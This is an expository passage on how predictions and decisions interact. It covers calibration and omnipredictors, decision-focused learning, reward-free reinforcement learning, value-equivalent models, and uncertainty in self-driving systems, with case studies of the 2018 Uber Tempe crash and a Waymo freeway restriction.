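Okoroafor and colleagues explain why omnipredictors work by comparing the real world with a simulated one, in which the predictor's probabilities are true. The argument has three steps:

1. In the simulated world, acting on the predictor with k_ℓ is the best policy by construction, so no rule in H does better.
2. If every rule in H has the same expected loss in both worlds, to within ε, then no rule can do much better in the real world than in the simulation.
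3. If acting on the predictor also has the same expected loss in both worlds, to within ε, then in the real world it loses at most 2ε more than the best rule in H.

The condition in step 2 is a form of multiaccuracy. It requires the predictor's errors, y − p(x), to average zero under every weighting in a set that depends on H and L. A forecaster who announces 30% every day is calibrated but not multiaccurate, because on days with a low barometer it rains 20 percentage points more often than she forecasts.

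Step 3 needs only a weak form of calibration, which Okoroafor and colleagues call proper calibration. Roughly, for any threshold, the forecasts above it must be right on average, and so must those below it. Ordinary calibration requires the forecasts at each value to be right on average. The weaker condition is enough because every loss that rewards honest probabilities is a weighted mixture of simple threshold decisions. So for a yes-or-no event, a predictor that works for every threshold decision works for every set of values.

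The first omnipredictors met a stricter condition called multicalibration, which came from research on algorithmic fairness. Multicalibration requires the errors to average zero under each weighting, even among cases that received the same forecast. For example, a multicalibrated disease predictor would be calibrated within each group of patients on a specified list. The definition doesn't involve any loss, but Gopalan and colleagues proved in 2022 that multicalibration produces an omnipredictor for every convex loss.

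Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that multicalibration is strictly harder to achieve than omniprediction. With n examples, its error cannot in general shrink faster than n^(−2/5), whereas the error of the best omnipredictors shrinks at about n^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes 100,000 examples for multicalibration and 10,000 for omniprediction. Multicalibration is harder because calibration and multiaccuracy place conflicting demands on the predictor. Calibration favors few distinct values, because checking that it rains on 37% of the days with a 37% forecast requires many days with exactly that forecast. But to be multiaccurate, the predictor has to follow the variation in its inputs, which takes many values.

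Okoroafor and colleagues reduce the amount of data needed by avoiding full calibration. An earlier general method needed on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ examples for an error of ε. Theirs needs about 1/ε², which, apart from logarithmic factors, is what a learner needs to minimise a single loss. Serving all bounded losses of the usual kinds thus requires almost no more data than serving one. Their method produces a complicated, randomised predictor, and Gibbs and Tibshirani later found a predictor that reaches the same accuracy without randomness.

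### Imperfect calibration and complicated outcomes

Forecasters in practice are only approximately calibrated. One measure of how close they come is smooth calibration error, which is roughly how far the forecasts would have to move on average to become perfectly calibrated. It is easy to estimate and changes only slightly when the forecasts do. But Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) show in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* that a predictor can have almost no smooth calibration error and still lead to the worst possible decisions.

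For example, suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster announces 49% before every rainy day and 51% before every dry one. Moving each forecast by one percentage point, to 50%, would make the forecasts calibrated. But a walker who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day, and would be right every day by doing the opposite.

Adding noise remedies this. If the walker adds a random number between −10 and +10 percentage points to each forecast before she acts, she is wrong on 55% of days instead of 100%, which is close to what she could achieve with a calibrated forecast of 50%. Gopalan and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for all bounded losses that reward honest probabilities. The guarantee compares the noisy predictor with noisy versions of other predictors, and it weakens as those predictors become less similar to the original.

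A provider can also repair the forecasts without knowing who will use them. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies the most that any user could gain by adjusting the forecasts before acting on them. No finite sample of forecasts and outcomes is enough to estimate this gain if every adjustment is allowed, but it can be estimated if adjustments must preserve the order of the forecasts. In that case, a standard procedure called pool adjacent violators finds one adjustment that is close to the best for every user. The procedure merges neighbouring forecasts when the events given the lower probability happened more often, so it would replace both 49% and 51% with 50%.

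Full calibration is harder to check for forecasts with many components, such as the demand for each of fifty products, because the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of components. In 2021 Zhao and colleagues proposed decision calibration, which requires forecasts to be right on average only among the cases in which a user would take the same action. A shop that uses demand forecasts to decide whether to open a second warehouse needs them to be unbiased over the days when it opens the warehouse and, separately, over the days when it does not. Checking this takes far fewer examples, but decision calibration is less independent of values, because somebody has to specify the actions and losses before anyone can tell whether a predictor meets it.

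The saving also depends on the losses. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers losses that are not linear in the outcome, such as those of an investor who penalises extreme losses heavily. It expresses them as linear functions of m features of the outcome, where m may be very large or infinite. If users always choose the action that looks best, checking decision calibration takes at least on the order of √m examples. If they instead respond smoothly, choosing better-looking actions with higher probability, the number of examples no longer depends on m. As with the walker's noise, the smoother response helps because a tiny error in the forecast can no longer completely reverse the decision.

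### Training a model for one decision

Omnipredictors match the best rule in a class, so the user needs a class whose best rule is good enough. If a model is too simple to describe the world, a designer may do better by choosing where it will be wrong.

The usual approach, predict-then-optimize, trains a model to predict the unknown quantities as accurately as possible and then chooses the action that looks best under its predictions. Decision-focused learning instead trains the model to make good decisions. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) introduces the difference with a choice between two routes, and a smaller version of that problem shows where the approaches differ.

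A driver chooses between two roads. Road A is a toll road that always costs her 4. Road B costs her 3, 3 or 12 when the traffic situation x is 0, 1 or 2, and the three situations are equally likely. She wants to predict B's cost with a straight line. The line with the smallest squared error is 4.5x + 1.5. An alternative is 4.5x − 1.

| Situation | True cost of B | Prediction of 4.5x + 1.5 | Prediction of 4.5x − 1 | Best road if A costs 4 | Best road if A costs 10 |
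|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 | −1 | B | B |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 3.5 | B | B |
| 2 | 12 | 10.5 | 8 | A | A |

When A costs 4, a driver using the least-squares line takes A in situation 1, where B would have cost less. The other line leads to the right choice in every situation, although its average squared error is 10.75, compared with 4.5 for the least-squares line. The driver's average cost is 3.33 with the other line and 3.67 with the least-squares line.

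Now suppose the driver comes to resent the toll more, so that A costs her 10, while the traffic stays the same. Using the least-squares line, she now chooses correctly in all three situations. The line that suited her old values predicts 8 in situation 2, so she takes B, which costs her 12. Her average cost is 5.33 with the least-squares line and 6 with the other.

The decision-focused line is also a poor statement of the driver's beliefs, because it mixes information about traffic with how much she minds the toll. A cost of −1 makes no sense as a prediction about traffic, and a reader who took the line as her estimate would conclude that she was badly misinformed.

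A designer who knows that the toll's cost may change can prepare for it. The line 9x − 6 leads to the right choice whenever A costs more than 3. If A costs 2, the line leads to the wrong choice in situation 0, where it predicts −6 and so favors B even though A is better. No straight line works for every possible cost of A, because it would have to predict exactly 3, 3 and 12 in the three situations. A model flexible enough to make those predictions would lead to the right choice whatever A costs, so accuracy and good decisions would no longer conflict.

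Decision-focused training is also difficult in practice. Liu defines the decision loss as the cost of the action that the predictions recommend, minus the cost of the best action. Small changes to the model usually leave every decision the same, so this loss is flat almost everywhere and jumps where a decision changes. Ordinary training methods use the slope of the loss to improve a model, so they can't improve it where the slope is zero. Researchers therefore train on smoother substitutes, many of which require solving the decision problem repeatedly.

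*A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (Wan and Liu, 2026) avoids this by using facts that hold for every decision problem with linear costs. Multiplying all the predicted costs by the same positive number never changes the decision, and mistakes tend to be more serious when the true costs are large. The method therefore trains the model to predict only the relative sizes of the costs and gives more weight to examples with large ones. This trains the model for a family of problems instead of a single one. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) handles objectives that change over time by updating the model after every decision, once the true costs are known.

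### When the model class is correct

If a model can represent the truth, training it for one decision is usually a mistake. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) show in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that training such a model just to predict can lead to good decisions with much less data than training it for the decision.

In Hu and colleagues' simplest example, a learner must find the point on a line where one action stops being better than another. The difference in loss between the two actions grows steadily with distance from that point, and each observation measures this difference with noise. Ordinary prediction averages all the measurements to locate the point. With n observations, the expected loss from choosing the wrong point shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Decision-focused training looks for the point that would have produced the lowest-loss decisions in the training data,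 so it cannot distinguish between candidates between the same two neighbouring observations. In the simulations, its loss shrank at about n^(−2/3). To cut the loss to a tenth, ordinary prediction needs ten times as much data and decision-focused training about 32 times.

Wan and Liu cite this result as evidence that decision-focused methods are mainly useful when the model class is wrong. Hu and colleagues likewise found that these methods help with simple, interpretable models that are bound to be wrong. The case for separating beliefs from values is therefore strongest when the model is flexible enough to describe the world. But flexible models usually need more data, so a designer with little data may have to choose between a simple model trained for a particular decision and a flexible one trained on too few examples.

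### Exploring before the goal is known

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, and it also has to decide what data to collect. An agent that pursues one goal learns a lot about the parts of the world that matter for that goal and little about the rest. If the goal then changes, it may lack the data to plan for the new one.

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Jin and colleagues formalised a setting in which an agent first explores without being given a reward. Someone then gives it a reward function, and it has to find a nearly optimal policy without collecting more data. To explore, the algorithm assigns an artificial reward of 1 to reaching a particular state at a particular time step, and learns a policy for getting there. It repeats this for every state and time step, then collects data by running a random mixture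 of the learned policies. The same data can be used for any number of reward functions, including ones people choose after seeing the results for earlier ones.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several uses for this. A robot arm may have to perform dozens of tasks, a regulator may want to test a deployed system against safety criteria written after the data was collected, and drug researchers may want to analyse a clinical trial for effects it was not designed to measure.

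The extra data can be substantial. Suppose the world has S states, and the agent has A actions and takes H steps in each episode. The table gives the number of episodes the agent needs to come within ε of the best total reward, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors.

| What the agent must be ready for | Episodes needed | Relative cost with S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function | SAH³/ε² | 1 |
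| M reward functions known in advance | SAH³ · log M/ε² | About 7 for M = 1,000 |
| Any reward function | S²AH³/ε² | 1,000 |

*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of S in the last row. To judge an action for one goal, the agent needs only one number for each state and action, the average value of what comes next, but to be ready for any goal it needs the probability of each of the S possible next states.

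The middle row comes from *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Learning 1,000 goals separately would take 1,000 times as much work as learning one, so the paper's agent uses a single model of the world for all of them. For each goal, it calculates an optimistic and a cautious estimate of how well its current policy would do, and it explores more often for goals where the gap between the two estimates is wide. With 1,000 states, the list would need about e^1000 goals before preparing for every possible goal took less work.

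The agent benefits from seeing the list while it explores. Ridel and Cohen study agents that must be ready for a list of moderate length without using it during exploration. Their guarantee has the same main term, SAH³/ε², plus a second term, S²AH⁴/ε. With 1,000 states, 10 steps and a total reward of up to 10, the second term is larger unless ε is below 0.0001. When ε is 0.1, the guarantee is no better than the one for agents that prepare for any reward.

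These figures assume that learning about one state reveals nothing about the others. More structure can remove the penalty. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) proves the claim in its title for linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and next-state probabilities are both linear functions of known features.

### Models that predict only value

Reward-free exploration gathers enough data to describe the whole world. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with limited capacity should instead model only the things that affect its plans.

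A planner evaluates an action by adding its immediate reward to the expected value of the next state, discounted for delay. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent if this calculation gives the same result with either model for every policy and value function in chosen sets. A model can be value equivalent to the real environment and still predict incorrectly what will happen.

For example, a robot's goal is to reach the right-hand room of three, so the left, middle and right rooms are worth 0, 5 and 10. Moving forward always takes it to the middle room, but its model predicts that it will end up in the left or right room with equal probability. The true expected value and the model's are both 5, so the model values this action correctly despite its wrong prediction. Then the robot's owner changes the goal to the left-hand room, which is now worth 10, and the other rooms are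 worth 0. Moving forward is now worth 0, but the model still values it at 5, so a planner using the model would choose it over an action that is really worth 4.

Requiring the model to be right for both goals would have prevented the mistake, because the only probabilities that give the correct expected value in both cases put the robot in the middle room with certainty. More generally, Grimm and colleagues prove that as a designer adds policies and value functions, the set of adequate models shrinks until it contains only the true model. If the agent cannot represent the true model, as with the straight-line models of road B, the set shrinks to nothing. For a world with S states, S independent value functions are enough to determine the true model if the policies cover every action.

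*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops a variant that, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), most closely matches how MuZero learns. MuZero, a DeepMind system, learned to play Go, chess and Atari games without being given the rules. Its designers trained its internal model to predict rewards, values and the moves that a search would choose, but did not directly train it to predict the next state of the game. The survey describes the resulting model as deliberately misspecified, accurate about value even where it is wrong about what the agent will observe.

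Training a model this way can fail even for the original goal. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) examines the loss used by MuZero and similar algorithms, which compares the value of a predicted state with the value of the state that actually follows. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, and the learner must choose between a correct model and one that always predicts a state worth 4. When the learner draws one prediction from the correct model and compares it with what happens, the values differ by 10 half the time, so the average squared error is 50. The other model's average squared error is 26, so the learner chooses it, even though it values the action at 4 and the true expected value is 5.

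The loss penalises the correct model for its own randomness. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several predictions from the model and subtracting an estimate of their variance. In the example, the variance is 25 for the correct model and 0 for the other, so the corrected losses are 25 and 26 and the learner chooses the correct model. Models that always predict a single next state do not have this problem, and Voelcker and colleagues prove that they can be enough to get one-step values right even when the world is random. In some of their experiments, models with randomness still performed better.

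### Paying for generality in advance

How general a model should be depends on how much its designer knows about the goals it will serve. If the goal is fixed and capacity is limited, a model shaped by that goal may be the best one available. If the designer can list the likely goals, preparing for all of them is often only slightly harder than preparing for one. A model that must serve any goal needs the capacity to represent the whole world and, in the hardest cases, S times as much data.

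A model shaped by values can still be stored in its own file, with a fixed interface to the planner. An engineer could attach a new reward to it without changing its code, as the robot's owner did. But the model is inaccurate about things the old reward ignored, and the new reward may depend on exactly those things. The engineer may then have to change the model too, even though the beliefs and values are written separately. An engineer who expects to correct an agent's values after training therefore has to build a more general model before knowing what the correction will be.

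## What must a self-driving system's perception tell its planner?

Engineers usually build a self-driving system from separate programs. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception detects, classifies and tracks objects. Prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path for the car, and control works the steering and brakes. In principle, beliefs about the road belong to perception and prediction, and values belong to the planner's cost function.

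A planner that minimises expected cost needs probabilities from the programs that run before it. Passing them on is called uncertainty propagation. Shah and colleagues observe that most autonomous vehicles do not account for this uncertainty, even when some of their components produce very uncertain outputs.

### What a best guess leaves out

Each stage loses something different when it passes on a single best guess.

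| Stage | Example of a best guess | What the next stage cannot take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A plastic bag, 40 metres ahead | The chance that it is a person, or that the distance is wrong |
| Tracking | One object moving at one speed | The chance that the detections came from two objects |
| Prediction | The oncoming car will go straight | The chance that it will turn across the lane |
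| Planning | One path for the car | What to do if the oncoming car turns after all |

Errors accumulate across stages because each stage treats its input as certain. If detection, tracking and prediction are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time.

Suppose a detector gives an object a 60% chance of being a plastic bag and a 40% chance of being a pedestrian. The planner assigns a penalty of 1 to braking, 1,000 to hitting a person, and 0 to driving over a bag. If the detector passes on only the label "bag", the car drives on, because driving over a bag has a lower penalty than braking. If the detector passes on both probabilities, the expected penalty for driving on is 0.4 × 1,000 = 400, so the car brakes. With these penalties, the car should brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian is above 0.1%, so it should brake even if the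 detector gives the object a 99% chance of being a bag.

An engineer could keep the labels and make the detector report "pedestrian" whenever the probability exceeds 0.001. The car would then brake when it should, but the detector would have the planner's penalties built into it, like the fire alarm trained on thinned data. If a lorry is following closely, the penalty for braking rises to 50 and the threshold to 0.05, so the car should drive on when the chance of a pedestrian is 1%. But the planner receives the same label, "pedestrian", as it would if the chance were 90%, and the car brakes in front of the lorry.

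### Errors that occur together

Even if the probabilities for each camera frame are accurate, whichever program combines the frames also needs to know how their errors depend on each other. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 10% of frames. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing someone in five frames in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the errors are fully correlated, perhaps because a dark coat blends into the background in every frame, the chance is 1 in 10. The risk differs by a factor of 10,000 even though the error rate per frame is the same.

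### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat. The timings below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). "Other" was the system's label for an unknown object.

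| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
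| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the delay ends and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the wheel |

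The sensors detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet away. The software predicted an object's path from the object's past positions and a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and measured their speed, but it never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

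With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard, or until the operator took over. A car at 43 mph travels about 19 metres in one second. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators it added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms.

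After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision. By then, braking that hard could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the system's known limitations, including its inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path.

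Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. The company reported that this version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The new version included other changes, so the test does not show how much difference keeping the past positions made.

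### Value judgements in Uber's software

The one-second delay reflected a judgement about harm. Waiting is sensible if false alarms are common, the operator is paying attention and needless hard braking is dangerous, as it can be when other cars are close behind. Another vehicle had hit the test car from behind in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, although the NTSB does not attribute these to needless braking. A planner with probabilities and estimates of how harmful each outcome would be could have weighed these risks in each emergency. Uber's engineers instead fixed the delay in advance, so it was the same however likely the object was to be a person.

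The rule against hard braking when a collision was unavoidable was also a value judgement, because it gave no weight to the benefit of hitting someone at a lower speed. The NTSB concluded that this rule increased the risk of testing on public roads. The limit on how fast braking could build up put smoothness ahead of a shorter stopping distance. At 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum of 7 m/s². After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which cuts this to 0.35 seconds. It also removed the delay and the rule against braking to reduce an impact.

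The software's treatment of pedestrians also depended on values, although it looks more like a belief. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported occasionally meeting people crossing away from crosswalks, so the probability was small but not zero. Whether an engineer can safely leave out a small probability depends on the harm that could follow. With the stakes in the plastic bag example, a probability of 1 in 500 is already too large to ignore.

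Changing only the planner's cost function could not have corrected these choices. Even with a much larger penalty for hitting a pedestrian, the planner would still have received a prediction of a stationary object beside the car's path.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Some designers try to state such judgements openly. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving technology company, propose a set of rules called responsibility-sensitive safety. The rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident. They can't guarantee that it will never be in one, because other drivers can crash into it.

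Under the rules, a car must keep enough distance to stop safely as long as other road users stay within stated limits. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in a residential street, and the limits allow her to accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow to a stop at the same rate. She would travel 25 centimetres while speeding up and another 25 while slowing down, so the car must be able to stay at least 50 centimetres from where she is standing.

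The rules also state which dangers a car may ignore. A car may assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not jump into the road, because planning for the worst at every hidden spot would make normal driving impossible. This assumption is partly a belief about how people behave and partly a judgement about who should bear the risk when they behave differently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that regulators should help set the numbers.

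*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars obeying the rules for following one another do not collide. The proof applies to a mathematical model of driving, so it holds for a real car only if the sensors are good enough for the model to describe the car's situation.

For ordinary driving, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measure the quality of sensing by its effect on decisions. Let Q(s, a) be the long-term value of action a when the true situation is s, and let π(s) be the best action in s. If the sensors report ŝ, their report is accurate to within ε when

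Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − ε

A sensing system is good if, with high probability, acting on its report loses at most ε compared with acting on the truth. This definition includes the planner's values, so nobody can grade the sensors until someone has written Q.

The paper illustrates this with a car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the car's lane, the car must start braking at 3 m/s² or more. If it is at the roadside, the car does not need to brake hard. A sideways error of 5 metres in the vehicle's estimated position is only about 3% of the distance, but it can confuse the lane with the roadside and lead to the wrong action.

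The remedy is to measure sideways position relative to the lanes. If Q changes by at most L for each unit of error measured this way, sensors with errors of at most ε/L are good enough. The planner's designers need to give the sensor engineers only the number ε/L, not all of Q.

For safety, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish between misses, where the system fails to recognise a dangerous situation, and ghosts, where it reports a danger that does not exist. Their target is at most one such error in a billion hours of driving. Testing that directly would take more than a billion hours, so they propose three separate sensing systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system has a probability of at most p of a miss and at most p of a ghost, the probability that the vote is wrong is at most

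6 · c · p²

Here c caps how much more often two systems fail together than they would if their errors were independent. With p = 1/100,000 and c = 1, the limit is 6 errors in 10 billion hours. Each system can then be tested separately on roughly 100,000 hours of data.

This saving relies on the sensors' errors being nearly independent. With the same p, the formula guarantees the target only if c is below about 1.7. If the three systems always failed together, the error rate would be 20,000 times the target. Tests lasting 100,000 hours could not measure c, because two independent systems would fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. The argument for a small c therefore comes from how the sensors work. For example, bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but are unlikely to confuse cameras. Fog affects cameras and lidar, which measures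 distance with laser light, but cameras tend to miss objects in fog while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there.

The voting rule is also a value judgement. A majority vote treats misses and ghosts alike. If one system's warning were enough, and the systems failed independently, they would miss a danger once in 10¹⁵ hours, but ghosts would be about 100,000 times more common than under a majority vote. The design needs reliable error rates for each system and a sound limit on how often they fail together, but it doesn't need a calibrated probability for every object.

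### Weighing risks between road users

The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) keeps probability and harm as separate numbers. For each possible path, it calculates the risk to every road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on factors such as the speeds and masses involved, the angle of impact and whether the person is inside a vehicle. The designers deliberately left out age and gender.

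The planner rejects paths above a maximum acceptable risk unless it has no alternative. It then scores the remaining paths by comfort, progress and risk. The risk score combines four principles:

- minimise the average risk to everyone
- keep the differences between people's risks small
- minimise the greatest possible harm, regardless of its probability
- give less weight to risks that a person is responsible for creating

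A designer sets the weights on these principles without changing the predicted probabilities. The following example uses only the first two principles, with equal weights. Path A passes close to a cyclist, while path B leaves the cyclist more room but exposes the car's passenger to oncoming traffic. Risks are given in thousandths.

| | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Score (lower is better) |
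|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Path B | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Path A, cyclist's risk halved by mistake | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| Path B, cyclist's risk halved by mistake | 4 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 5.25 |

With the correct risks, the planner chooses path B. If the predictor underestimates the collision probability for cyclists by half, the planner chooses path A. An observer might conclude that the designers cared little about fairness to cyclists, even though the weights had not changed. The planner therefore needs probabilities that are calibrated for each kind of road user, as well as on average. Geisslinger and colleagues warn that bias in the risk model automatically affects the ethical decision.

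Their planner also assumes that the total risk of colliding with a given road user equals the highest risk at any one moment, because the risks at successive moments are not independent. If a path has a 10% chance of collision at each of five moments, the planner counts 10% in total, whereas independent risks would give 41%. The planner's figure is the lowest total consistent with the five separate risks.

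In 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights on the principles, the planner moved risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, compared with a planner that protected only its own passengers. The simulation did not test the responsibility principle. The model included uncertainty only about where other road users would go, so it assumed perfect detection. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final weights to public debate. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) makes another value adjustable by letting the planner switch between minimising risk from the car's point of view and from that of other road users.

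### Planning with uncertainty

Recent planners pass more of the uncertainty to their decision modules. The system in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives its decision module the probabilities that another car will go straight, turn left or turn right, along with the uncertainty in both cars' positions. In 100 simulated crossings of an intersection, the system had no collisions, while a planner that assumed the other car would keep going straight at the same speed collided in 36. The system collided in 29 crossings with random intentions in place of the estimated ones, and in 5 with overconfident estimates of the cars' positions.

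A hundred trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The caution also made successful crossings slower, at 11.9 seconds on average compared with 7.7 for the simpler planner.

Giving a planner more information about uncertainty does not help if the planner cannot use it. Xu and colleagues also tested a planner that used the same estimates of intention and movement but had to keep a safe distance at every predicted moment. The uncertainty sometimes grew until the required distance was wider than the lane, leaving no permissible path. With this planner, the car collided in 10 trials and reached its exit in only 58.

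Xu and colleagues' system discards information at the last step by acting only on the other car's most likely intention. Suppose that car has a 90% chance of going straight, with a collision risk of 0.5%, and a 10% chance of turning left, with a collision risk of 90%. The total risk is about 9.5%, but the system would consider only the 0.5%, which is below its threshold of 1%. Xu and colleagues chose this rule because an average can understate the danger from an unlikely turn, but in this example their rule understates it much more. They add that the position estimates become less certain when two intentions are almost equally likely, which makes the system more cautious. This protection is weaker when one intention is much more likely than the other.

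Shah and colleagues tested how the quality of uncertainty estimates affects planning. They compared two nearly identical predictors, one of which could also use probabilities for what kind of object each road user was. With predictions eight seconds ahead, a planner using this predictor scored 0.79 on a combined measure of driving quality, against 0.55 with the other. The test data did not include these probabilities, so the scores do not measure the benefit of supplying them during a drive. The predictor that led to better driving predicted positions less accurately but estimated their uncertainty better, so the accuracy of a predictor's best single guess can be a poor measure of how well it supports planning.

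Shah and colleagues then multiplied the better predictor's uncertainty by different factors before passing it to the planner. Cutting the uncertainty to a quarter increased the car's progress from 0.60 to 0.70 and reduced the average time to a potential collision from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds. An engineer could get a similar effect by giving progress more weight in the cost function.

Planners have limited time, so some designs try to identify which uncertainties matter to the plan. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) estimates how much the planner's costs would fall if each uncertainty were resolved. The plan depends on whether an object in the lane is a bag or a child, but not on whether an object on a distant pavement is a bin or a postbox. The estimate uses the planner's cost function, so values help determine where the system looks more closely.

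### End-to-end driving

The designs above are modular. An end-to-end system instead trains perception, prediction and planning together as one network, as *SUPER-AD* (2025) explains. Perception can then learn whatever improves the driving, and engineers don't have to decide in advance what each part should pass on. Xu and colleagues object that such a network's uncertainty is hidden in its parameters, so nobody can inspect the safety margins.

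*SUPER-AD* shows that an end-to-end system can explicitly estimate the uncertainty in its perception and use that estimate to guide the planned path. But an explicit estimate does not make the system's beliefs independent of its values. If engineers train the whole network to meet one driving objective, perception may learn to ignore things that objective does not reward, as the value-equivalent models in the previous section do. A new objective might then require retraining perception as well as the planner.

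### Waymo and California's freeways

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break. Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country. The California restriction will remain until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

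A car that drives into a coned-off area needs better perception if it did not detect the cones, but may need a different cost function if it did.

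## How do badly calibrated probabilities reverse decisions about harm?

A system can detect a danger, have the right costs, and still choose wrongly because its probability is wrong. The warehouse fire alarm has a cost of 1 for a false alarm and 19 for a miss, so it rings when the probability of fire is above 0.05. Suppose the true risk is 0.08, but the alarm computes 0.03. It stays silent because it calculates an expected cost of 0.03 × 19 = 0.57 for silence and 0.97 for ringing. At the true risk, silence has an expected cost of 0.08 × 19 = 1.52, and ringing only 0.92.

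### Odds and costs

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. In terms of odds, the threshold rule is to act when

[p / (1 − p)] × [C_miss / C_false_alarm] > 1

Whether the alarm rings depends only on the product of the odds and the cost ratio. The true risk of 0.08 has odds of 0.087 and the alarm's estimate of 0.03 has odds of 0.031, so the alarm understates the odds by a factor of 2.8. This has the same effect as cutting the cost of a miss from 19 to about 6.8. An alarm that always understates the odds this much and has a cost of 19 starts ringing at a true risk of about 13%, the same as an accurate alarm with a cost of 6.8. The calibration error therefore changes the alarm's decisions as if someone had lowered the cost of a miss without saying so.

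In practice, the alarm rarely misstates every level of risk by the same factor. But as long as the reported risk rises with the true risk, the alarm behaves like an accurate one with a different threshold, which is the true risk when it reports 0.05. If the alarm makes only this one decision, errors that don't move a report across 0.05 do no harm.

### Measuring calibration

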